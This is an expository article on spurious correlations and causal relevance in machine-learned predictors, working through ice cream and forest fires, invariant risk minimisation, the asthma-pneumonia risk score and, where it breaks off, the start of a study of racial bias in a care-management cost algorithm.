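# Spurious correlation and causal relevance in learned predictors: from ice cream and forest fires to protected attributes

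## Correlation, cause and what a predictor learns

A spurious correlation is an association between two variables where neither causes the other. For instance, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and the number of forest fires, so sales figures help to predict fires even though ice cream doesn't cause them. The idea comes from statistics and has become a practical concern in machine learning, where a program learns from past examples to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a scan shows pneumonia. The result is called a learned predictor, or model. Its features are the quantities it uses to make predictions, which may be columns of data or patterns it has learned to detect.

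A feature is causally relevant if it causes the outcome or results from it. Ice cream sales neither cause forest fires nor result from them, but they can still improve a model's predictions of fires. Such a correlation may break in new data, making the predictions fail. It may also hold but track people's race or sex, in which case accurate predictions can still treat people unfairly.

### How correlations arise

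Two events are positively correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent: p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). The simplest explanation is that one causes the other. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of weather stations, where altitude lowers the mean temperature. A table of altitudes and temperatures looks the same whichever is the cause. Influence can also run both ways, as when warming melts sea ice and the darker water absorbs more sunlight, causing more warming.

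A common cause, which statisticians also call a confounder, is a third variable that influences two correlated variables. Countries with more breeding storks have more human births, and Mooij and colleagues point to land area as one obvious reason. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the example of a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The following numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020). Suppose the food is tainted one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. The correlation disappears when the tainted and untainted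 nights are considered separately. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

Selection also produces correlations. Across all cars, a flat battery and a broken starter motor are presumably unrelated. But a mechanic sees only cars that will not start, and among those, a car with a good battery is much more likely to have a broken starter than one with a flat battery. Finally, as Boston University's *Causal Inference I*, a lecture for data-science students, points out, anyone who compares enough variables will find some that match by chance.

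The causal reading of "spurious" goes back at least to a 1954 article by the economist Herbert Simon. Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death, contained the common-cause principle: if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, some earlier common cause explains the correlation, which disappears when that cause is held fixed. Philosophers still argue over exceptions, such as entangled particles and events that overlap by definition. The principle is a good working rule for the data that predictors use, once one has ruled out selection and chance. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from changing it.

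### Seeing and doing

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The theatre company's graph has an arrow from tainted food to her illness and another to his, but none between the two illnesses.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system alone. This erases every arrow into X on the graph, because X no longer depends on its usual causes. If the leading man learns that his colleague is ill, her illness is evidence that the food was tainted. The chance that it was tainted rises from 10% to 47%, and his own risk rises with it.

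P(he is ill | she is ill) = 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1 = 0.43

Now suppose a jealous understudy drugs her. She is just as ill, but her illness is no longer evidence about the restaurant, so the chance of tainted food stays at 10%.

P(he is ill | do(she is ill)) = 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.17

The two lines differ only in the weights on tainted and untainted food. When a common cause is present, this difference in weights is the only difference between observing a variable and intervening on it.

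Someone with only the table of observations cannot tell which of these numbers applies to a decision. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, illustrate this with invented data on two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, so disabling it reduces the trait, whereas gene B only shares a common cause with the trait, so disabling it does not change the trait. With two variables and no further assumptions, a larger sample would not help, because "A causes B", "B causes A" and "something else causes both" can all generate the same data. Telling them apart requires an experiment or outside knowledge.

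### Ordinary training has no term for cause

Most predictors learn by empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training for short. The developer collects m examples, each with features x and a known outcome y, picks a measure of error (the loss), and has a computer search for the function f with the lowest average:

(1/m) × [loss(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + loss(yₘ, f(xₘ))]

This formula does not account for how x and y came to be related. By this measure, a feature that lowers the average error is worth using, whether it is a cause of y, a symptom of y or a coincidence in the sample.

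How far this can go is clear from a small example in Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), *Invariant Risk Minimization*. A variable X₁ varies at random with variance σ². The outcome Y equals X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ². A third variable, X₂, equals Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is

Ŷ = X₁ × 1/(σ² + 1) + X₂ × σ²/(σ² + 1)

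With σ² = 10, the effect gets a weight of 10/11 and the cause only 1/11. The average squared error is about 0.9, compared with 10 for a rule that uses the cause alone. But the weights depend on σ², so a model trained in one setting is slightly wrong in another, and it can be very wrong under an intervention on X₂. If somebody sets X₂ to a million, the prediction jumps to roughly 909,000 while Y doesn't change. The rule Ŷ = X₁ is much less accurate in the original setting, but changes to X₂ don't affect it.

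More data of the same kind would not change those weights. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that scaling does not easily resolve the problem, and that even more diverse data may not be enough. But a correlation in the training data does not prove that the finished model relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026) is a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, meaning decision rules that work on the training data through a spurious correlation and fail when that correlation breaks. It separates the attributes that correlate with the label from those the model exploits, since a model may exploit only some of them. Finding out which ones it uses requires testing the model itself.

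Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. It takes data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, each with its own distribution, and favours features for which a single prediction rule is best in all of them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary training on book reviews, news articles and film plots. The researchers planted misleading cues that were generated by the label, shared a common cause with it, or came from selection. On data like the training data, ordinary training was more accurate in all nine combinations of text type and cue origin, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the cues, the invariant method was more accurate in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The larger gains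 probably overstate what a developer would get in practice, because a complete reversal is about the harshest test possible and the training environments differed in just the way the method needs. Developers more often see the loss on familiar data, which helps explain why they keep using features that they know to be fragile.

### Which features for which use

A useful feature can therefore be related to the outcome in one of three ways. It may cause the outcome, as tainted food causes the leading man's illness. It may be an effect, or symptom, of the outcome, as his illness is of tainted food. Or a third variable may connect the two, as with his illness and hers. Which of these kinds of feature a system should use depends on what the system is for.

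All of them can be used for forecasting in a setting that does not change. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state that both genes in their example remain good predictors of the trait as long as nobody interferes.

Transfer to a new setting is harder because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Predictions from symptoms, which are effects of the outcome, are vulnerable to changes in how common the outcome is. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) describes prediction from effects as ubiquitous in machine learning. In reading handwritten digits, for example, the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the program has to infer the intention from the image. In the theatre example, the leading lady's illness implies a 47% chance of tainted food. If the restaurants improve and serve tainted food only one night in a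 hundred, the same illness implies a chance of about 7%, although food poisoning works exactly as before. Links through a third variable can fail in even more ways, for example if the actors stop dining together. Causes seem the safest choice, since the process by which a cause produces its outcome often stays the same from place to place. But that process can change too, and a model that uses only causes may be much less accurate, as in the example with X₁ and X₂.

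Anyone who wants to change an outcome needs to know what causes it. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, imagine a government that imports storks to raise the birth rate because a model predicts births from storks. In Boston University's lecture, hospital visits predict death within the year because sick people go to hospital, but closing the hospitals would not save them.

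Knowing that a feature causes an outcome does not settle whether it is fair to judge people by it. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics forbids certain decisions to depend. Which characteristics count, and for which decisions, varies between legal systems. A proxy is a variable that carries information about another variable that is unmeasured or excluded. Deleting the column for sex from a table of job applicants therefore does not remove information about sex if height, first name or hobbies remain. A proxy may also be a cause of the outcome. Height differs between men and women, and it can also affect how well someone stacks high shelves. An employer who uses height to choose shelf stackers still has to justify the result, even though height is causally relevant to the job.

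### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In machine learning, the meaning of "spurious" has moved away from its causal definition. Arjovsky and colleagues call the link between X₂ and Y spurious, even though Y causes X₂, because the link is unstable and should not be expected to hold in future as it did in the past. *UNMASK* uses a purely statistical definition, under which any attribute that changes the probability of a label counts as spurious, usually including a genuine cause.

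Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, tried to measure the extent of the drift. They searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, screened out irrelevant and low-quality ones, and coded the remaining 287 by the one or more reasons each gave for objecting to a correlation.

| What researchers ask of a correlation | Papers | Share |
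|---|---|---|
| It generalises to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It does no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| A human would use it for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| It is causal | 12 | 4% |

The two authors devised the categories themselves, and they must have used some judgement to decide what "spurious" means in a loosely worded introduction. Still, changing a few disputed codings would make little difference to the gap between 44% and 4%.

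A correlation can be spurious in one sense and not in another. In one of Bell and Wang's examples, the phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. The two are correlated although neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious by the causal definition. It is also very stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. In online abuse detection, a correlation that generalises can do harm. Abusive posts disproportionately target minority groups, so a mention of such a group is a stable predictor of abuse, but a filter that relies on it will flag harmless posts that contain the word "gay" or "lesbian".

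The causal and stability senses tend to coincide. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers restaurant reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" go with praise because the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. The link between "pizza" and praise is therefore non-causal, and it is also more likely to fail elsewhere, since reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein argues that any useful definition of "spurious" needs this sort of knowledge about the subject. A complete causal model of language is out of reach, but partial knowledge can be enough to build a test. For example, a film's cast should not by itself decide whether a review is favourable, so a developer can swap the actors' names and check whether the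 prediction changes.

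## Ice cream sales and forest fires, worked through with numbers

The pairing of ice cream sales with forest fires goes back at least to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Silver writes that both rise in the summer heat, but that buying a pint of ice cream doesn't set fire to the Montana brush (p. 187, as cited in the philosophy textbook *Inferring and Explaining*). The Decision Lab's *Correlation vs Causation* lists drownings, sunburns and shark attacks, which also become more common when people buy more ice cream.

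Silver says of the fires that "there is no causation". LibreTexts' *Correlations and Causes* calls this a little careless, since ice cream sales and fires have a common cause. In the same chapter, Silver describes a correlation with no cause behind it, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *gmo statistics part 24 correlations* (2012). From 1967 to 1997, the US stock market gained an average of 14% over the rest of the year when a team from the original National Football League won the Super Bowl, and fell by almost 10% when a team from the original American Football League won. The indicator was right about the market's direction in 28 of those 31 years, and then it began to fail. Nothing connected football to share prices, so there was no reason for the pattern to last. Because hot weather increases both ice cream sales and fires, a forecaster can expect this summer's correlation to continue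 next summer.

### The model

All the figures in the model below are invented for illustration.

Let T be a summer day's temperature, I the day's ice cream sales and F the number of forest fires. All three are departures from the average, so a negative F means fewer fires than usual. T has mean 0 and variance 1, and the other two follow from it:

I = T + e₁

F = T + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to each other and to the temperature. e₁ covers things like a broken freezer or a late delivery, and e₂ covers things like lightning or a dropped cigarette. The causal graph has an arrow from T to I and another from T to F, but none between I and F. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) draws the same graph for ice cream and shark attacks, with summertime as the common cause. The straight lines are a simplification,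 because the effect of temperature can level off. Bell and Wang point out, for example, that warm weather fills café tables only until every table is taken.

The variance of I is 1 + 1 = 2, and so is the variance of F. Their covariance, which measures how far they depart from their averages together, comes only from the part they share. That part is T, so the covariance is 1. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

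1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5

If a forecaster sees only the sales figures, the best straight-line rule multiplies I by the covariance of I and F divided by the variance of I, which gives I/2. When sales are 2 above average, the rule forecasts 1 more fire than usual. It halves the figure because, on average, half of any excess in sales is due to heat and the other half is noise unrelated to fires. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton noticed the same shrinkage around 1889. According to The Decision Lab, Galton saw that tall men had longer forearms than average, but that their forearms were not as far above average as their height. Neither caused the other, and Galton called them "co-related".

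To see how good the rule is, compare its average squared error with that of a forecaster who always guesses the mean. Guessing the mean costs the whole variance of F, which is 2.0. For the ice cream rule, the miss on any day is

F − I/2 = T/2 + e₂ − e₁/2

and its average square is 1/4 + 1 + 1/4 = 1.5. Ice cream sales therefore remove a quarter of the error, without having any effect on fires.

A forecaster who also knows the exact temperature can do better by predicting F = T. The prediction then misses by e₂, and the error is 1.0, the lowest any rule can achieve in this model. The best weight on ice cream is now zero, because once T is fixed, the only thing left in the sales figures is e₁, which is unrelated to fires. Ordinary training would find this weight, up to sampling error. In the example by Arjovsky and colleagues in the previous section, by contrast, an effect of the outcome kept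 a large weight even though the cause was also in the model, because an effect carries information about the outcome's own noise. A feature linked to the outcome only through a common cause lacks that information, so an exact measurement of the cause makes it redundant.

### Banning ice cream

A government that notices the correlation might restrict ice cream until sales are 3 below average. This intervention, written do(I = −3), replaces the equation I = T + e₁ with I = −3 and leaves the equation for fires unchanged. F is still T + e₂, with mean 0 and variance 2, so the restriction prevents no fires.

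Average fires when sales happen to be 3 below average: −1.5

Average fires under do(I = −3): 0

When sales are that low without a ban, the day is probably cool, and cool days have fewer fires. The ban lowers sales without lowering the temperature. An official who read the ½ in the forecasting rule as an effect would promise 1.5 fewer fires a day, but the number of fires would not change. The ½ is the correct weight for forecasting, but the effect of sales on fires is 0. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on regression in epidemiology, warns that methods suited to finding one of these numbers may not suit the other.

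*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) reaches the same result for drownings. If ice cream sales had been low on a day when they were high, all else equal, about as many people would have drowned. In the fire model, changing sales has no effect on the number of fires, either on a given day or on average. A day with T = 1 and e₂ = 0.5 has 1.5 more fires than usual, even if someone changes the price of ice cream.

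### A promotion and a warmer climate

So far the forecaster has worked under the conditions that produced the data. Two changes to those conditions affect the ice cream rule quite differently.

Suppose first that ice cream makers start a promotion, with discounts on days that they choose without regard to the weather. Sales now depend on the discounts and no longer on the heat, although they vary as much as before, with variance 2. The forecaster carries on using I/2. Because I and F are now unrelated, their variances simply add up in the error:

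2 + 2/4 = 2.5

This is worse than the 2.0 from always guessing the mean. The forecast goes up and down with the discounts, and those movements are pure error. If the promotion runs on only a fraction p of days, the average error is 1.5 + p, so the rule still beats the mean when p is less than half.

Suppose instead that the climate warms by 2 and nothing changes in the ice cream trade itself. Average sales and average fires both increase by 2. The forecast I/2 increases by only 1, so it is 1 too low on average. That adds 1² to the old error of 1.5, which again gives 2.5. A forecaster who keeps guessing the old mean is 2 too low on average and has an error of 2.0 + 2² = 6.0. The spurious feature helps a great deal here because people buy more ice cream in the warmer climate, so the forecast reflects part of the warming.

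| Rule | Original conditions | During the promotion | After warming by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the old mean | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Ice cream, I/2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Exact temperature, T | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Spurious features can remain useful under some distribution shifts. Sales fail as a predictor of fires under the promotion because it removes the effect of temperature on sales. Warming changes the temperature but leaves its effects on sales and fires in place, so sales still carry information about temperature. Test scores from the original conditions are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to work out which kind of change to expect. To do that, the developer has to know why sales and fires are correlated and what might disturb the correlation.

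Temperature does well in every column, but a rule based on it can also fail. If a new network of firebreaks halved the effect of heat, so that F = T/2 + e₂, temperature would still be a cause of fires, but the old temperature rule would have an error of 1.25, the same as guessing the mean.

### A noisy thermometer

If the forecaster has the temperature T itself, including it in the model makes ice cream drop out. Suppose instead that the nearest weather station is some way from the forest and its thermometer reads W = T + e₃, where e₃ is another noise term with variance 1.

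Thermometer readings and ice cream sales are now equally good measurements of the same temperature, so the best rule gives them the same weight, k. The miss is

F − k(W + I) = (1 − 2k)T + e₂ − k·e₃ − k·e₁

with an average square of (1 − 2k)² + 1 + 2k². This is smallest at k = 1/3, so the best predictor is (W + I)/3, with an error of 1.33. The thermometer alone would give W/2 and an error of 1.5. Ice cream has kept a third of a unit of weight in a model that "includes temperature", and dropping it would make the forecasts worse.

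The weight on ice cream sales depends on how noisy the thermometer is. If the thermometer's noise has variance v, the best weights are 1/(2v + 1) for the thermometer and v/(2v + 1) for ice cream sales.

| Noise variance v | Weight on thermometer | Weight on ice cream | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
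| No thermometer | – | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The weight on ice cream falls to zero only if the thermometer is perfect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) made the same point in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, using simulated data on ice cream and deaths in swimming pools. Over 120 simulated summer days, the correlation between the two was 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt on a seven-point scale lowered the correlation to 0.33, which was still statistically significant. Only 40% of the variance in those ratings reflected the actual temperature. Controlling for the recorded temperature instead lowered the correlation to −0.02. In 10,000 repetitions with the ratings, a spurious link remained 92% of the time. The fire model happens to give similar correlations of 0.5 with no controls, 0.33 after controlling for W, and 0 after controlling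 for T.

More data makes this mistake more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard significance test would wrongly credit a feature with a contribution of its own, which should happen 5% of the time. With correlations of only 0.2 and measurements that were 80% reliable, the rate was 25% in a sample of 30,000. With 40% reliability, it was 76%. The leftover correlation exists in the recorded data, so a larger sample makes it easier to detect. Ice cream sales improve predictions of deaths based on the heat ratings, but it is a mistake to conclude that they would improve predictions based on the heat itself.

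Their finding that the problem is worst when measurements are moderately reliable, and shrinks again when they are very poor, needs correcting. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced it to an assumption that the feature and the common cause are always measured equally badly. When only the measurement of the common cause gets worse, the spurious association keeps growing, as the weight on ice cream does in the table.

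We can repeat the previous section's changes with the noisy thermometer. During the promotion, (W + I)/3 has an error of 1.78, compared with 1.5 for W/2, so the forecaster would have done better to leave ice cream out. After warming by 2, the error of (W + I)/3 is again 1.78, but that of W/2 rises to 2.5, because two imperfect measurements pick up more of the warming than one.

Few real datasets record causes without error, and many omit them, so other features often serve as proxies. The arithmetic is the same if W is a lender's rough record of an applicant's income and I is the applicant's neighbourhood. The lender's model could include recorded income and still give weight to neighbourhood, even if where people live had no effect on whether they repay.

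### The case for prediction without causes

Many practitioners don't see this as a problem. Eric Siegel, a former Columbia professor who founded a series of conferences on predictive analytics, makes their case in KDnuggets' *Why Ice Cream Is Linked to Shark Attacks*. Siegel argues that if ice cream sales go up, we can infer that a shark attack has become more likely, and we don't need to know why in order to take precautions. Siegel also quotes the chief analytics officer of the New York City mayor's office, who said in an interview that "causation is for other people." Another of Siegel's examples is that men who eat breakfast have a lower risk of heart disease. Breakfast may protect them, or men who skip it may lead more stressful lives, but screening the men who skip it could be useful either way.

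Ignoring causes can be reasonable when the goal is prediction. O'Reilly's *Business Data Science* gives an example where it's hard to see what a causal inquiry would add. People who rent the film *Frozen* also tend to like *Sing*, and the common cause is probably that they have small children. A shop can use the link to recommend *Sing* without asking about children. According to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business on the economist Susan Athey's work, it doesn't really matter how or why a prediction algorithm works in a stable environment, since anyone can measure how well it does on test data. Causal claims are much harder to check.

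The fire model shows how much a forecaster can gain this way. Suppose a fire service can afford extra crews on half the days of the summer. If it picks the days at random, they will have an average number of fires. If it picks the days with above-average ice cream sales, they will have 0.56 more fires than average, assuming that the variables follow bell curves. Picking the hottest days would give 0.80, so the sales figures provide about 70% of the benefit of knowing the temperature exactly. Ice cream sales don't have to cause fires for this to work, because the crews act on the fires themselves.

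Once the promotion breaks the link between sales and the weather, choosing days by ice cream sales is no better or worse than choosing at random. As a numerical forecast, however, I/2 did worse than guessing the mean, so how much harm a broken correlation does depends on what people use the forecast for.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) make the same defence in medicine. In *Precision psychiatry*, they reply that an article overstated its case when it called non-causal prediction models potentially futile or even harmful. They argue that a trial can establish that a treatment lowers risk on average, and a prediction model can then identify the patients at high risk, who would benefit from more help. The model's features need not be causes of anything. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a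 year. Clinicians can use it to decide whom to assess further or offer extra support, such as treatment for substance misuse or help with unstable housing.

This argument is good when the people at highest risk are also the people whom the treatment helps most, but they may not be. Siegel makes this point in another episode of the same web series, and it considerably limits the claim about sharks. A company that posts a $2 brochure to the customers most likely to buy will waste many copies on people who would have bought anyway. It needs to know whom the brochure would persuade. In a study of public toilets that Siegel cites, signs reminding people to wash their hands raised the rate of washing with soap from 50% to 69%. The rate rose from 61% to 97% among women but stayed at around 37% among men. A model that predicted who would fail to wash would direct the signs at men, on whom they had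 no effect.

Siegel's solution is uplift modelling, which predicts how much a treatment would change the outcome for each person. It requires an untreated control group, because nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the brochure. Siegel concedes that most companies predict outcomes instead, often for good reason, since uplift models are harder to build and evaluate.

*Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* notes that causal inference can be seen as a special kind of prediction problem, where the aim is to predict what a variable would be under a counterfactual supposition. But past records alone cannot solve this problem, as with the two genes in the previous section, and even *Everything Is Prediction*, which treats prediction as the basic task of statistics, accepts this. In the fire model, the rule I/2 could pass every test on a million summers and still be wrong about the ban.

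Acting on a forecast can also change the environment, so the condition of a stable environment is harder to meet than it looks. According to *From algorithms to action*, models that predict patients' outcomes assume that doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions. If doctors use the model to make different decisions, the assumption fails. In *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, Jessica (2025) presents a paper written with Lydia Liu, Deb Raji, Angela Zhou and others that describes such systems, once in use, as policy interventions themselves.

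Suppose the fire service, instead of choosing days, now sends out crews in proportion to the ice cream forecast, and the crews prevent exactly the excess fires that the rule predicts. Fires are now F = T + e₂ − I/2, and the covariance between sales and fires becomes 1 − 2/2 = 0. A developer who retrained the model on the new records would find that ice cream had no predictive value and might well drop it. The service would then have no reason to send extra crews on hot days. While the service still used the forecast, the ban on ice cream would cause harm. With sales held 3 below average, the service would keep crews at home, and there would be 1.5 more fires a day than usual. Ice cream sales would now causally affect the number of fires, because the fire service was using them as a predictor.

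In that story the policy works, which makes the forecasts look useless. But if doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients a model predicts will die, more of those patients may die, making the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that developers and hospitals should focus less on predictive performance and more on how a model changes treatment and patient outcomes.

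## Hospital risk scores: asthma patients and the cost of care

Doctors treat patients according to how ill they seem, and hospital records show how those patients fared after treatment. The predictions of a model trained on these records therefore reflect the treatment as well as the illness. Such a model can predict the recorded outcome well and still lead to harmful decisions, as two medical risk scores show. Relying on the first, for pneumonia, would have meant sending home some of the patients in most danger. Using the second, for long-term illness, left out Black patients who were sicker than the White patients selected.

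### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Greg Cooper of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues published a comparison of methods in 1997. One of those colleagues, Rich Caruana, later returned to the data, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened.

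The most accurate models were neural networks, which are hard to interpret. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The project also tried a rule-based system. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

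The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, a talk on the same case, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Leaving that aside, the causal graph has two routes from asthma to death:

Asthma → death (raises the risk)

Asthma → intensive care → death (lowers the risk)

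In the records, the second route outweighed the first. Asthma did affect who died, so the correlation was not spurious in the way that the link between ice cream and fires is. But part of asthma's effect went through the doctors' decision about treatment, which the score was meant to guide.

A hypothetical example shows the danger. Suppose 30% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if sent home, and 5% would if sent to intensive care. Doctors send a randomly chosen 90% of these patients to intensive care and the rest home.

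P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 30%

If 7.5% of asthma patients and 11% of other patients die, asthma looks protective. A hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% would send home all the asthma patients, and their death rate would rise to 30%. The hospital's reliance on the old correlation would make it disappear, and a model retrained on the new records would associate asthma with a higher risk of death.

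The researchers decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients. It had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct that, but they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

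Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the project's datasets. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and had 46 features, such as age, temperature and blood tests. The model adds up one risk curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect any curve and redraw it. On the 4,352 patients held back for testing, its AUC was 0.857, higher than the 0.843 for logistic regression and the 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read.

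Like the old models, the new one learned that asthma lowers the risk. It learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain do too, probably because these patients also receive earlier or more intensive care. The rule-based system of the 1990s had not produced a rule about chest pain. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the old neural network probably learned that pattern, and a similar one for heart disease, without anyone noticing.

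A readable model only helps if the reader recognises the mistake. The asthma error stood out because asthma appeared to lower risk. If good treatment had made a dangerous condition look less dangerous than it is, but still harmful, a doctor might well have approved the curve. Caruana and colleagues could not explain every detail of their model. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67, perhaps because people's insurance and habits change when they retire, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently or by chance.

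### What to do with the asthma feature

The simplest fix is to delete the asthma feature. In the invented example, if one patient in ten has asthma, the model would then give asthma patients the overall average risk of about 10.7%, which is better than 7.5% but still far below 30%. The model might also recover some of the pattern through proxies such as wheezing and chronic lung disease.

Caruana and colleagues also suggest redrawing the curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk. This corrects the direction of the effect, but an expert has to supply its size. A developer could instead leave asthma patients out of the training data, but the model would then learn nothing about them. A developer could also record all of them as having died, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this confuses receiving care with dying.

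Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, but not for treatment decisions. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they usually get, and for that purpose 7.5% is the right answer.

For treatment decisions, a better solution is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) gives an example in which a patient's risk is 7.5% when treatment is ignored, which assumes that doctors will treat patients as they did in the data, and 30% if the patient is never treated. Only the untreated risk can inform the decision to start treatment.

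It is also much harder to estimate. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) found two broad approaches. One combines a prediction model with treatment effects from clinical trials, and the other estimates everything from patient records. The records would be enough in the example because doctors chose at random whom to send home. Real doctors would send home the patients who looked least ill, and perhaps only 12% of those would die. Adding a column for treatment and training as usual would not remove the bias from this selection. *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification* (2023) notes that this approach rarely gives the correct risk.

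If doctors sent every asthma patient to intensive care, there would be no untreated asthma patients to learn from. To estimate untreated risk, *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) requires training data that includes at least some people who went without the treatment. A trial that sent asthma patients home at random would supply the missing data, but no ethics board should allow it. For these patients, the expert's redrawn curve may be the best available option.

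*Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) is about adapting an existing model to a place where treatment patterns differ, such as one where only 10% of people can get a treatment. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) covers treatments that doctors keep adjusting as the patient's condition changes. Each adjustment also alters the condition, so bias builds up over time. According to the paper, a model can predict the recorded outcomes very accurately while getting the effects of treatment systematically wrong.

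A model can also use doctors' actions as a feature. In the pneumonia data, patients had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. How well such a feature works depends on the doctors' judgement. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a model always puts a 75% probability on the outcome that the clinician's action suggests. If the action suggests the right outcome 90% of the time, the average squared error is 0.1125. If it does so 60% of the time, the error is 0.2625, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

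Monitoring a model's accuracy after launch would not reliably reveal harm. If a hospital sent asthma patients home, accuracy would fall, because patients the model had rated as safe would die. But a harmful model can also make its own predictions come true, as in the previous section, and so remain accurate. In an example from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the end-stage cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited go without it and die sooner. Accuracy can also fall for a good reason, as when the fire crews prevented the fires that the ice cream rule had forecast.

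A hospital should therefore test the score together with the treatment it triggers. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) proposes comparing patients just above and just below the score at which treatment starts. These patients have nearly the same risk but receive different care, so a difference in their outcomes is evidence of the treatment's effect. The motivating case was a score used to refer older emergency patients to a fall-prevention clinic. In simulations, estimates were stable with 3,000 patients, but they applied only to people near the threshold.

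### Cost as a stand-in for need

Unlike the pneumonia score, which had the right target, death, but under the wrong treatment, the second score had the wrong target. Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used.

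The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later health records. Their sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

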